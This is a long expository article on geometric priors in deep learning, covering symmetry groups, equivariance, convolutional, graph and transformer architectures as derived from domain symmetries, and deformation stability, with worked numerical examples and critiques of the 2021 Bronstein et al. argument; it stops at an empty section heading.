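# Geometric priors in deep learning and the geometry of learned representations

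## What is a geometric prior, and why should learning need one?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks. A neural network is a layered function with many adjustable weights, and it turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Geometric deep learning is an approach to designing and classifying these networks by the symmetries of their data. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small shift to the left, and a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces. A geometric prior is an assumption of this sort, based on the structure of the space underlying the data, that a learning method has before it is given any examples. In *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), the best-known statement of the approach, Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues set out to derive the main kinds of neural network from principles of symmetry.

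People often discuss geometric priors alongside a different claim, also called geometry, that distances and directions inside a trained network correspond to relationships between meanings.

### Learning as a choice among functions

Supervised learning, the simplest setting, starts from N examples. Each is a pair (x, y), where x is an input written as a list of d numbers (say, the pixel values of a photograph) and y is its label. Bronstein and colleagues assume, to keep the picture simple, that some unknown function f produces the labels without error, so that y = f(x), and that the examples are independent draws from one probability distribution. The task is to find a function h that agrees with f on new draws. The measure of failure is the expected loss

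R(h) = E[ L(h(x), f(x)) ],

where L might be half the squared difference between the two outputs. Nobody can compute R, since it depends on inputs that nobody has seen yet. The average loss on the N examples is available, and a large modern network can often drive that to zero.

Zero error on the examples doesn't show that a network has learned the right function, because infinitely many continuous functions pass through any finite set of points and can disagree wildly everywhere else. The universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved around 1990, establish that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, provided the layer is wide enough. Such a network can represent the right function along with every wrong one that fits the same examples. The theorems contain no rule for choosing between them,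 so they describe the problem of learning more than they explain why neural networks work. *Foundations of Supervised Learning*, a draft chapter of the textbook being developed from the 2021 text, recommends reading the theorems sceptically for a related reason. They guarantee that some network gets close, without specifying how large it must be or how many examples it takes to find it.

A learning method therefore needs some way to choose among functions that fit the training data equally well. Whatever makes it prefer some of them over others is its inductive bias, or prior. The bias can be explicit, as when we choose a measure of complexity c and take the function with the smallest c among all those that fit the examples. Cubic splines minimize c = ∫ |f″(x)|² dx, which gives the least bent curve through the given points. For networks, a common choice of c is the sum of the squared weights.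 The bias can also come from the training procedure. Gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. On a least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations, gradient descent started from zero ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though nothing in the loss favors that solution over the others. Finally, the bias can come from the architecture, the fixed wiring of the network, which determines what functions are available and how easily training reaches them.

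### The curse of dimensionality

The obvious assumption about f is that it is smooth, meaning that similar inputs have similar outputs. Signal processing relies on this assumption, which works very well when f has one, two or three input variables but fails when it has more.

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, so the output never changes by more than the input does. Suppose each of the input's d coordinates ranges from 0 to 1, and we know only that f is 1-Lipschitz. How many examples do we need to approximate f to accuracy ε?

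If we divide the d-dimensional cube of possible inputs into cells with sides of length ε, there are 1/ε cells along each axis and ε^(−d) in all. We can then define a function with a small bump in each cell, where each bump has a height proportional to ε and a coin toss decides whether it points up or down. The function is still 1-Lipschitz, and an example from one cell gives no information about the bumps in other cells. A learner with no examples from most of the cells has to guess the direction of the bumps there, and will be wrong about half the time. One example per cell is also enough, up to a constant factor, because every new input then shares a cell with a labelled one. The number of examples needed is therefore on the order of ε^(−d). Bronstein and colleagues sketch the same construction with one bump in each of the 2^d corners of the space.

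With ε = 0.1, a function of one input needs ten examples, a function of two needs a hundred, and a function of ten needs 10^10. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3072 inputs, so a function of it needs 10^3072 examples, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Even the coarse version, with one bump per corner, needs 2^3072 examples, or about 10^925. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality in the 1950s.

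*Towards Geometric Deep Learning*, a popular account of the same ideas in The Gradient, illustrates the cause. Under a smoothness assumption, an example is informative about a ball of inputs around it. The largest ball that fits inside a square fills 78 per cent of it, and the largest inside an ordinary cube fills 52 per cent. In ten dimensions the share is about a quarter of one per cent (the article prints 0.01, or 1 per cent, which is too high), so nearly all of the space is far from any given example.

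Assuming a smoother function lowers the count, but not by enough. If f has s well-behaved derivatives, the count falls to the order of ε^(−d/s). For the thumbnail, ten derivatives reduce it from 10^3072 to about 10^307. Getting back to ten billion would take around 307 derivatives, and we have no reason to think the function from pictures to labels is that smooth.

Learning can also escape the curse of dimensionality without geometry if f depends only on a few combinations of its inputs, so that f(x) ≈ g(Ax), where the matrix A reduces the d inputs to a much smaller number k. Bronstein and colleagues grant that a plain network with one hidden layer can exploit this structure, but they doubt that real tasks have it. They give the example of blurring a photograph, a reduction of this kind that keeps most of the gist but loses a good deal of information. One example is thin evidence, and more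 would help because the case for geometry rests partly on setting this alternative aside.

### Domains, signals and symmetries

The 3072 numbers in a thumbnail are arranged on a grid, three to a pixel, and a plain list of them leaves out which pixels are neighbours. Bronstein and colleagues call the set of places where the data sits the domain, written Ω. They call the data the signal, a function x that gives each place u a value x(u). For a photograph, the domain is the grid of pixels and the signal is the colours. For a global weather map, the domain is a sphere. In some problems the domain varies from one example to the next. Different molecules, for instance, have different networks of atoms and bonds.

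Thinking about the domain helps because it is much simpler than the space of possible inputs. The grid has two dimensions and 1024 points, while the possible images on it form a space of 3072 dimensions. The symmetries of the grid are easy to list, but hardly anyone could list the symmetries of the larger space that matter for recognising cats.

A symmetry is a reversible transformation that leaves some chosen property unchanged. Turn a square piece of paper by 90 degrees and it covers the same patch of table as before. The same goes for turns of 180 and 270 degrees, and for leaving the paper alone. Any two of these four moves, done one after the other, add up to one of the four: a turn of 90 degrees followed by one of 270 is the same as doing nothing. Each move also has another that undoes it. A set of transformations like this is a symmetry group. The formal definition has four conditions:

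- Closure: doing h and then g gives a member of the set, written gh.
- Identity: the set contains a move e that changes nothing.
- Inverse: each g has a g⁻¹ with gg⁻¹ = g⁻¹g = e.
- Associativity: (gh)k = g(hk).

The order in which symmetries are applied can matter. Counting mirror flips as well as quarter turns, a square has eight symmetries, and a turn followed by a flip generally gives a different result from the same flip followed by the turn. An equilateral triangle has six symmetries, all of which can be built by combining a 120-degree turn and a flip.

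A transformation of the domain also transforms the signals on it. When g rotates a picture, each place u takes the colour from the place that g moves to u. In symbols, (g·x)(u) = x(g⁻¹u). This is the same as multiplying the list of 3072 numbers by a matrix that reorders its entries. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices to group elements a "representation" of the group. Because the word has a different meaning for neural networks, the phrase "a group acting by matrices" is clearer.

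A function f is invariant under a group if transforming the input does not change the output, that is, if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in the group and every x. A good cat detector is invariant under shifts, because whether a photograph contains a cat does not depend on where the cat is in the frame. A function is equivariant if the output transforms in a matching way, that is, if f(g·x) = g·f(x). Software that traces the cat's outline should be equivariant under shifts, because when the cat moves ten pixels to the right, the outline should too. The input and output may be different kinds of object, in which case g acts on each in its own way. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which g does nothing to the output.

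These properties make symmetry a prior, because they rule out candidate functions however well those functions fit the examples. If we assume that shifting a picture doesn't change the correct answer, for example, we can discard every function that gives different answers for a picture and its shifted copy.

Choosing which symmetries to assume is a judgement about the task, and it can be wrong. Most objects can still be recognised when a picture is turned upside down, but a 6 can no longer be told from a 9. A laboratory slide may go under the microscope either way up, so a mirror image of a tissue sample is as good as the original, while a mirrored road sign may mean something else. The draft chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* considers the extreme case in which somebody knows all the symmetries of the labelling, including those that swap one particular cat photograph with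 another and leave everything else in place. One labelled example per class would then be enough, because these symmetries would connect it to every other member of the class. Nobody could know all of them without already knowing the labels, but people can know the symmetries of a domain in advance, which is why those are useful.

A symmetry is built in if the architecture guarantees it for every setting of the weights. A learned symmetry is one that a trained network has, exactly or roughly, even though its architecture does not guarantee it. One common way to encourage learned symmetry is data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples. The statistics of the data can also be symmetric, regardless of any network, as when cats appear about equally often on the left and right of photographs.

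### The argument of 2021

The study of geometric priors in deep learning is modelled on Felix Klein's Erlangen Programme of 1872. Geometers by then had several geometries besides Euclid's and no clear account of how they were related. In a research prospectus written on his appointment at the University of Erlangen, Klein proposed to define each geometry by a group of transformations and to study the properties they leave unchanged. Euclidean geometry studies lengths and angles, which rotations and translations preserve. Affine geometry also allows stretching and shearing, which can change lengths and angles but preserve parallelism. The Euclidean group is contained in the affine group, which is contained in the still larger projective group, and these inclusions show how the geometries are related. Bronstein and colleagues see a similar disorder in deep learning, with a "zoo" of architectures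 and few principles to connect them, and they propose to organise it in the same way.

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can learn a generic function of many variables from a feasible number of examples.
2. The tasks people care about are not generic. They inherit regularities from the physical world, chiefly symmetry and scale separation (the possibility of handling local detail first and passing summaries to coarser levels).
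3. Successful architectures encode these regularities.
4. So deep learning succeeds, at least in part, because its architectures exploit the geometry of the domains its data live on.

It is a mathematical result that generic functions in the smooth classes described above cannot feasibly be learned. The claim that real tasks have these regularities is empirical, and it is plausible for photographs and molecules but less obvious for, say, legal documents. One can check whether a given architecture encodes a symmetry by inspecting its connections. Even together, these points do not justify the word "because", since the curse of dimensionality shows that learning needs some strong prior but not that the prior must be geometric.

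The hedge in the conclusion comes from the draft *Introduction* to the textbook, which states that the revival of deep learning "owes, at least in part, to these insights". According to the chapter *Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, symmetry alone does not break the curse of dimensionality. If quarter turns make no difference, each example is worth four, but dividing 10^3072 by four does not help. Much of the reduction has to come from scale separation, together with a tolerance for transformations that are only nearly symmetries.

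Bronstein and colleagues aim to provide a common mathematical framework for the architectures that already work: convolutional networks, used mostly for images; recurrent networks, for sequences; graph neural networks, for molecules and other data made of nodes and links; and transformers, the design behind current language models. They also aim to provide a theory that engineers should be able to use to design a network that respects the known symmetries of a new kind of data.

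They also limit their subject to architectures, leaving out surrounding procedures such as self-supervised learning (training on unlabelled data), generative modelling and reinforcement learning, along with most techniques for optimising and regularising a network. This is a reasonable way to keep a long text manageable, but it weakens the argument. Training is itself a source of inductive bias, as shown by the least-squares example, which they also mention. We cannot tell from architectures alone how much of the required prior comes from the architecture and how much from the training.

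The textbook's *Preface* acknowledges that architectures without rigorous mathematical underpinnings often top the benchmarks. It suggests several reasons: the data may not reflect the symmetries of the real problem, a well-funded design may win through tuning alone, and an architecture tailored to one field may beat a principled general one. The emphasis in 2025 was more modest than in 2021. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) describes inductive biases as particularly important where data are scarce, and notes that the field has converged on transformers for most kinds of data.

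The 2021 text was meant as a first version of a book. Bruna's web page lists the book as a 2023 MIT Press title, but it was not published that year. All the draft chapters are now free to read on the *GDL Book* website, which in early December 2026 still listed the final MIT Press version as forthcoming "in 2026".

### A second claim, about what networks learn

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. One can treat this list as a point in a representation space that has one dimension for each number. Distances and angles in this space depend on how someone chooses to measure them. The second claim is that the geometry of this space corresponds to relations of meaning. For instance, photographs of similar things would be close together, and a difference in meaning might correspond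 to a consistent direction.

The two claims are easy to confuse, and Culcu (2025) does so in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*. Culcu credits Bronstein and colleagues with the view that deep learning's success stems from geometric priors. The next sentence describes a representation space in which distances, angles and clusters match semantic relationships. Culcu offers this description as background, without an experiment or citation, and nothing in the previous sentence supports it.

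The 2021 argument concerns how a network's output changes when the input domain is transformed. The claim about meaning concerns the arrangement of points that training produces. Either can hold without the other. A network built to be invariant under shifts obeys that symmetry perfectly even with random weights, before it has learned anything about cats. In a network trained on text, the words "cat" and "dog" are arbitrary strings of letters, and no shift or rotation of the page turns one into the other. If their representations end up close together, the cause must be how people use the words or how the network was trained, not a symmetry of the domain.

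The claims are related in one respect. If a network's representation is invariant under shifts, all shifted copies of a photograph map to the same point in representation space. If it is equivariant, the copies map to different points, and a known transformation leads from one to the next. A symmetry of the domain therefore determines how the representations of a picture and its transformed copies relate to each other, but not how the representations of two different pictures do. For example, no symmetry of the pixel grid determines whether cats end up nearer to dogs than to lorries.

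## How does a symmetry determine the design of a network?

If we assume a symmetry, we rule out many functions, but we still don't have a network to train. For that we need layers that obey the symmetry whatever weights training produces. Bronstein and colleagues call their general recipe for building such layers the blueprint of geometric deep learning. Much of the recipe follows from one fact about linear functions.

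### From linear invariants to the blueprint

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers. Suppose we want a cat detector that is invariant under shifts, and we try to make do with the linear part alone. To keep the shifts reversible, let pixels that leave the picture at one edge return at the opposite edge. If f is linear and invariant under a group G of |G| shifts, then

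f(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x) = f( (1/|G|) Σ g·x ),

where both sums run over all g in G. The first step holds because every term in the sum equals f(x), and the second because f is linear. So f depends on the picture only through the average of its shifted copies. Each pixel of that average mixes all the pixels of the original in equal parts, which makes it a blank sheet in the picture's mean colour. A photograph of a cat and the same pixels in random order have the same mean colour, and no linear invariant function can tell them apart. Bronstein (2024), in *Geometric Priors*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, states the result for groups in general: the group average is the only linear invariant.

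Linear equivariant maps are far richer than linear invariant ones, because their output still has a value for every place. The nonlinear function also preserves equivariance. The usual choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It treats every pixel alike, and a shift only moves values from pixel to pixel, so shifting before or after the ReLU gives the same result. If B is the linear equivariant map and σ the nonlinear function, then σ(B(g·x)) = σ(g·B(x)) = g·σ(B(x)). We can stack as many of these layers as we like and average over all places at the end to make the output invariant.

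On a ring of four pixels, for example, the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have the same mean. Adding each pixel's right-hand neighbour to it and subtracting 1 gives (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), which still have the same sum. ReLU then replaces the −1 with 0, so the sums become 1 and 0. The network can now detect two adjacent bright pixels anywhere on the ring, which it could not do without ReLU.

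The whole stack, read from right to left, is

f = A ∘ σ_J ∘ B_J ∘ P_{J−1} ∘ … ∘ P_1 ∘ σ_1 ∘ B_1.

- Each B is a linear equivariant map, and its entries are the weights that training adjusts.
- Each σ is a nonlinear function that acts on every place separately.
- Each P is a local pooling step, which merges neighbouring places into a coarser domain and so puts scale separation into the network.
- A is an invariant summary of all the places that remain, such as their average.

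According to Bronstein and colleagues, even a shallow network of this sort can approximate any invariant function if a suitable nonlinear summary replaces the final average. This result has the same limits as the universal approximation theorems for plain networks. The priors supply conditions that an architecture must meet but do not fully specify it. The number of layers, for example, must still be found by experiment.

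An invariant function can also be built without equivariant layers. One way is to average any network's output over every transformed copy of the input. This takes little computation for the four quarter turns of a square, but it is infeasible for the orderings of a set of 20 objects, which number 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18. Another way, called canonicalization, is to turn each input to a standard pose before the network processes it. This requires a reliable way to find the standard pose. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) discusses this method.

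### The ring of four pixels

The ring is small enough that we can write out exactly what a symmetry does to a layer. We number the pixels 0 to 3 and give each a single brightness value, so the input is x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃). A general linear map multiplies x by a 4 × 4 matrix B with 16 free weights. The entry in row u and column v is the weight of pixel v in the output at pixel u.

Let S be the shift that moves every value one place to the right, so that Sx = (x₃, x₀, x₁, x₂). Equivariance requires BS = SB, which means that shifting the input by one place shifts the output by one place. The entry of B at (u+1, v+1) must then equal the entry at (u, v), with indices taken modulo 4. Each entry therefore repeats along a diagonal that wraps around the matrix, so B has only four free weights.

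```
any linear map      commutes       also local     commutes with
                    with shifts                   all permutations

w1  w2  w3  w4      a  b  c  d     a  b  0  d     a  b  b  b
w5  w6  w7  w8      d  a  b  c     d  a  b  0     b  a  b  b
w9  w10 w11 w12     c  d  a  b     0  d  a  b     b  b  a  b
w13 w14 w15 w16     b  c  d  a     b  0  d  a     b  b  b  a

16 weights          4 weights      3 weights      2 weights
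```

The output of the shift-equivariant map at pixel u is a·x_u + b·x_{u+1} + c·x_{u+2} + d·x_{u+3}. The map applies the same four weights at every pixel round the ring, so it is a convolution with filter (a, b, c, d). If we also require the output at a pixel to depend only on that pixel and its two neighbours, then c = 0 and three weights remain. This requirement is a further assumption that shift symmetry doesn't imply. The blueprint takes it from scale separation.

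We can check one shift by hand. With a = 2, b = 1, c = 0 and d = −1, each output is twice the pixel's own value, plus its right neighbour, minus its left neighbour. For x = (3, 1, 0, 2) the output is (5, −1, 1, 7). If the input is shifted to (2, 3, 1, 0), the output is (7, 5, −1, 1), which is the old output moved one place to the right.

The same map does not commute with other reorderings. Swapping the first two pixels of x makes the first output 3, while swapping the first two outputs instead makes it −1. To commute with every permutation, the map must give the same weight to every pair of different pixels, because some permutation carries any such pair to any other. This leaves only two weights, one for the pixel itself and one for all the others.

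A general linear map from a grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels to another of the same size has 1,048,576 weights. The number falls to 1024 if the map commutes with shifts, to 9 if its filter also covers only a 3 by 3 square, and to 2 if the map commutes with all permutations of the pixels.

Conversely, every matrix with these repeating diagonals commutes with the shift. Bronstein and colleagues conclude that we need not assume convolution, because any linear map with shift symmetry is already a convolution. They also derive the Fourier transform from this symmetry. Convolutions on a ring commute with one another, so they share a set of patterns that each convolution only rescales. These patterns are the waves of Fourier analysis. On four pixels, two of them are the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which the map above multiplies by a + b + c + d and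 a − b + c − d respectively.

*On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* (2018) extends the result to any compact group, a class that includes all finite groups and the rotations of space. Its main theorem is that a feed-forward network is equivariant if and only if each of its layers is a generalised convolution. We have to read this as applying only to networks in which each layer is equivariant, because averaging an arbitrary network over the group also gives an equivariant function, even when the network's layers are not convolutions.

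### Shifts and turns: convolutional networks

For a picture, the ring becomes a grid, and the filter becomes a small square of weights that slides in two directions. A colour picture has three channels and a deeper layer may have hundreds, so each output channel applies a separate filter to each input channel and sums the results. Adding ReLU and pooling between these layers, and an average over pixels at the end, gives a convolutional network.

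Networks used in practice are less strictly equivariant than the algebra suggests. Photographs do not wrap round at their edges, and *HexaConv* (2018) notes that convolution is exactly equivariant only on an infinite plane, and only locally equivariant in practice. Pooling that keeps every second pixel leaves a network equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels. Many designs also flatten the last grid into one long list and pass it to a plain network, and Bronstein and colleagues point out that this loses the invariance altogether.

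Ordinary convolution does not commute with rotation. If we rotate a picture and then apply a filter, we get a rotated version of what the original picture would have given with the filter turned the opposite way. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, derive this and then repair it by applying every filter in all four orientations. Their group convolution is

(x ⋆ θ)(g) = Σ_u x(u) θ(g⁻¹u),

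where θ is the filter and g runs over all combinations of shifts and quarter turns. The output has a value for each position and each orientation, so every filter produces four maps. When the input makes a quarter turn, each map turns with it and the four maps also change places in a cycle. Filters in later layers therefore have to cover orientations as well as positions. The programming is simple: make four rotated copies of the filter and run an ordinary convolution with each.

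Cohen and Welling tested the design on 62,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits. A plain seven-layer convolutional network misclassified 5.03 per cent of the test digits. With group convolutions, and a maximum over the four orientations only after the last convolution, the error was 2.28 per cent. Taking that maximum after every layer, which makes the features invariant to rotation from the start, gave an error of 3.21 per cent. This agrees with the argument from linear invariants. A network that discards orientation early can no longer detect whether the strokes of a digit have the right orientation relative to one another.

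The comparison held the number of weights roughly constant, but not the amount of computation. Using half as many filters, each in four orientations, gives twice as many maps per layer. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra maps rather than from having the right symmetry. The paper's second test also suggests this. Objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, mostly stand upright, so rotation is not a symmetry of the data. Building in quarter turns and mirror flips still cut the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45 to 6.46 per cent. Cohen and Welling infer that the method can help even when the symmetry is incomplete. This may be because small details such as edges and corners occur at all angles even when whole objects do not.

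The pointwise nonlinear function works here because a quarter turn only moves numbers between places. It fails when the group also mixes the numbers at a single place, as rotations do when each place carries a vector, such as the force on an atom. Lippmann and Hamprecht give a two-dimensional example. A half turn sends the vector (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and ReLU then gives (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and the half turn then gives (−1, −1). Networks for molecules therefore need a different nonlinear step. Bronstein and colleagues describe a 2021 design by Satorras and colleagues in which the nonlinear functions receive only the atoms' features and the distances between atoms, neither of which a rotation changes. Those functions then determine how far each atom moves along the lines joining it to the others.

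### Reorderings: sets and graphs

A set has no order, but a computer has to store its members in some order. A network that processes sets should therefore commute with all permutations, and the last matrix of the ring example is the right layer for this. *Deep Sets* (2017) proves that a linear layer with one number per member is permutation-equivariant if and only if its matrix has one value along the diagonal and one value everywhere else. With several features per member, these two values become two matrices. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) writes the layer's output for member x_i as L₁(x_i) + L₂(Σ_{j≠i} x_j), where L₁ is applied to the member itself and L₂ to the sum of the others. To get one answer for the whole set, we can apply the same small network φ to every member, add the results, and apply a second network ρ to the sum.

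Graphs add links between the members, now called nodes. We can record the links in an adjacency matrix A, with a 1 in row u and column v if nodes u and v are joined and a 0 otherwise. Renumbering the nodes reorders the rows of the feature table X and both the rows and the columns of A. If P is the permutation matrix for this reordering, an equivariant layer F must satisfy F(PX, PAPᵀ) = P·F(X, A).

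*Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks* (2018) counts the free weights in a linear map that respects this symmetry. A map from one n × n table to another has a weight for every choice of four indices, two for the input entry and two for the output entry. Permuting the nodes doesn't change which indices coincide, so weights whose indices coincide in the same pattern must be equal. Four indices can coincide in 15 patterns, which gives 15 free weights however large the graph is. The same count gives the 2 weights for sets, where two indices are either equal or different. *A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups* (2021) corrects the claim for very small graphs. With three nodes, for example, four indices cannot all differ, so only 14 weights remain.

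Linear invariants capture as little about graphs as they do about pictures. An adjacency matrix has only two, the sum of its diagonal entries and the sum of all its other entries, and for an ordinary graph these only count the links. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) describes the same remedy, a stack of equivariant layers followed by a single invariant layer.

Most graph networks use locality as well. In message passing, each node u collects a message from every neighbour, combines them in a way that ignores their order, and updates its own features:

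h_u = φ( x_u, ⊕_{v∈N(u)} ψ(x_u, x_v) ).

Here N(u) is the set of neighbours, ψ computes a message, ⊕ is a sum, mean or maximum, and φ does the update. In the simplest versions, the message is the neighbour's features times a fixed weight, while attentional versions compute that weight from the features of the two nodes.

Restricting a network to local messages excludes some functions that permutation symmetry allows. For example, no such network can distinguish a ring of six identical nodes from two separate triangles made of the same kind of node. In both graphs, every node has two neighbours just like itself, so every node receives the same messages at every layer.

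### Transformers and the order of words

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a vector h_i. Three learned matrices turn that vector into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. In the attention step, the new vector for token i is Σ_j w_ij v_j, with weights

w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m).

Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, matches each part of a transformer layer to a part of message passing. The product w_ij v_j is the message from token j to token i, the sum combines the messages, and the small network that then processes each token separately updates it. Every token receives a message from every token, including itself, so the graph is complete.

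Reordering the tokens only reorders the terms of each sum, so the attention step is permutation-equivariant. On its own, it would turn "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" into the same three vectors in a different order. Word order affects meaning in language, so designers deliberately break this symmetry in two ways.

Position encodings change the input by adding to each token, before the first layer, a vector p_i that depends on the token's place in the sequence. The layers keep their symmetry, but "dog" in first place and "dog" in third place enter them as different vectors. The original transformer uses sine and cosine waves of various frequencies for this. Bronstein and colleagues connect these with the Fourier waves of a ring and interpret them as an implicit assumption that the tokens lie on a grid. The assumption is soft, and Joshi calls the encodings hints, because training can give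 them more or less influence depending on what helps with the task. Rotary encodings, common in current language models, affect the attention weights only through the distance between two tokens, which restores a symmetry under shifts of the whole text.

A causal mask removes links from the graph so that a language model learning to predict the next token has no access to that token. It sets w_ij to zero whenever j comes after i, so each token receives messages only from itself and earlier tokens. The first token has one incoming link, the second has two, and so on. Since no two tokens have the same number of incoming links, the only permutation that preserves the graph is the one that leaves every token in place.

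A mask therefore breaks the symmetry even without position encodings, although the effect takes two layers to reach every token. Suppose we swap the first two of three tokens. In the first layer, the third token still sums over the same three values, so its new vector does not change. The vectors of the other two tokens do change, because a different token now comes first and can attend only to itself. In the second layer, the third token attends to these changed vectors, so its own vector now depends on the order.

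### Which came first, the network or the derivation?

The table follows the one by Bronstein and colleagues, with a row added for the networks of Cohen and Welling.

| Architecture | Domain | Symmetry group |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Grid | Shifts |
| Group-equivariant convolutional network | Grid | Shifts and quarter turns, with or without mirror flips |
| Spherical convolutional network | Sphere | Rotations in three dimensions |
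| Mesh convolutional network | Curved surface | Bending that preserves distances along the surface; changes of local reference direction |
| Deep Sets | Set | Permutations |
| Graph neural network | Graph | Permutations |
| Transformer, without position encodings or mask | Complete graph | Permutations |
| LSTM, a recurrent network for sequences | Line of time steps | Time warping (local speeding up and slowing down) |

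The best-known architectures in the table came before the theory that derives them from a domain and a group. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, usually credited as the first neural network with built-in shift invariance, took its layers of local detectors from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex. Yann LeCun and colleagues developed trainable convolutional networks from 1989 onwards. Wood and Shawe-Taylor first analysed neural networks in terms of groups acting by matrices in 1996, in work that Bronstein and colleagues call "unfortunately rarely cited". The general theorems about convolution came in 2018. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces*, published that year, classifies equivariant convolutional networks by their groups and lists LeCun's work as the case of plain shifts.

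However, symmetry motivated this line of work from the start. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a theorem about groups that limits what single-layer networks can learn about invariant properties, and this was one of the main reasons for studying networks with more layers. Fukushima's stated aim was pattern recognition "unaffected by shift in position", and he met it with a design borrowed from biology. The proof that convolution is the only linear solution came later.

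Graph networks also predate their theory. Chemists and computer scientists built early forms in the 1990s, and a group in Siena introduced the name in the 2000s, over a decade before the count of 15 linear maps. The case that symmetry determined the design is even weaker for transformers. Their designers wanted a translation system that would train faster than recurrent networks, which process one word at a time. *My Body is a Cage* (2020) credits the complete-graph reading to Battaglia and colleagues in 2018, a year after the architecture appeared, and *X-LogSMask* (2026) states it as a theorem. The reading is correct, but it explains little of the transformer's success with language, because language models have to break the symmetry it identifies.

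The group-equivariant networks of 2016 are a better test of the theory, since Cohen and Welling chose the group first, derived the layer from it and then measured the error. *Deep Sets* and the graph layers of 2018 also began from a symmetry, as did many of the later networks in the 2018 classification, which used groups for hexagonal grids, three-dimensional images and spheres. None of these is as widely used as the transformer. Joshi attributes the transformer's lead over other graph networks to hardware, because graphics processors multiply large dense matrices very efficiently, while message passing over sparse links is orders of magnitude slower to train.

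## Why is exact symmetry not enough?

Most harmless changes to a photograph or video are not exact symmetry transformations. Bronstein and colleagues give the example of a video in which two objects move in different directions. The scene means much the same from one frame to the next, but no single shift of the whole picture turns one frame into the other. The same is true when a cat stretches. Exact invariance under shifts therefore does not guarantee that a cat detector will ignore most of the changes it should ignore.

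Small deformations do not form a group, because composing many of them can produce a large one. Widening a picture of a cat by 1 per cent leaves the cat recognisable, but doing so seventy times doubles the picture's width. If we add all the small smooth deformations to the symmetry group, it must also contain everything we can build from them, including a deformation that bends a 1 into a 7. A network invariant under that group could not tell the two digits apart.

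### Stability in place of invariance

Bronstein and colleagues replace exact invariance with a limit on how much the output may change. Let τ be a deformation and τ·x the deformed signal. A function f is deformation-stable if, for every signal x,

‖f(τ·x) − f(x)‖ ≤ C · c(τ) · ‖x‖.

The left side is the change in the output. On the right, ‖x‖ is the overall size of the signal, and C is a constant that does not depend on the signal. The quantity c(τ) measures how far τ is from a true symmetry. It is zero when τ belongs to the group, so the inequality then reduces to exact invariance.

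For pictures and shifts, the usual cost comes from the displacement field v, which gives the distance and direction that the content at each place u has moved:

c(τ)² = ∫ ‖∇v(u)‖² du.

A shift moves every place equally, so v is constant, its gradient ∇v is zero, and the shift costs nothing however far it goes. Widening a picture of width and height 1 by 1 per cent moves each place by a hundredth of its distance from the left edge, which gives a cost of 0.01. (The 2021 text writes the formula with τ itself, but a shift has zero cost only if we read τ as the displacement.)

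A similar inequality holds when the domain changes, for example when a few friendships in a social network form or end. It replaces c(τ) with a distance between the old graph and the new one, such as the smallest number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

### Fourier waves and wavelets

Some exactly invariant functions are badly unstable. The Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of waves, with a coefficient for each frequency ξ. Shifting the signal by a distance a multiplies that coefficient by e^(−iξa), which has magnitude 1, so the coefficients' magnitudes are exactly shift-invariant. They also retain much more information about a picture than its mean colour does.

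If a picture contains a fine ripple with 1000 cycles across its width, only about 990 cycles fit into the same width after a 1 per cent stretch. The Fourier transform has separate coefficients for 1000 and 990 cycles, so the large magnitude moves from one coefficient to the other. The lists of magnitudes before and after the stretch hardly overlap, and the difference between them is about as large as the lists themselves. A stretch of only 0.1 per cent has the same effect on a ripple of 10,000 cycles. Bronstein and colleagues write the relative change as O(1), meaning that it need not shrink with the stretch, so no constant C satisfies the inequality.

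This is a worst case, and it depends on fine detail. The finest ripple a 32-pixel-wide picture can show has 16 cycles, and a 1 per cent stretch changes that by only 0.16 of a cycle.

A wavelet is a short ripple that occupies only a small part of the picture. The wavelet transform W compares the signal with copies of this ripple at many positions and widths. Because each copy lasts only a few cycles, it responds to a whole band of frequencies, and the bands are wider for finer ripples. Ripples of 1000 and 990 cycles fall in the same band, so the stretch changes the coefficients only slightly. If ε bounds the gradient of the displacement field, then

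‖τ·(Wx) − W(τ·x)‖ / ‖x‖ = O(ε),

so the error is at most proportional to the stretch. This is approximate equivariance, since the coefficients still move when the picture moves. To get a stable invariant, a network has to combine them in stages, from fine scales to coarse ones.

### Do trained networks become stable?

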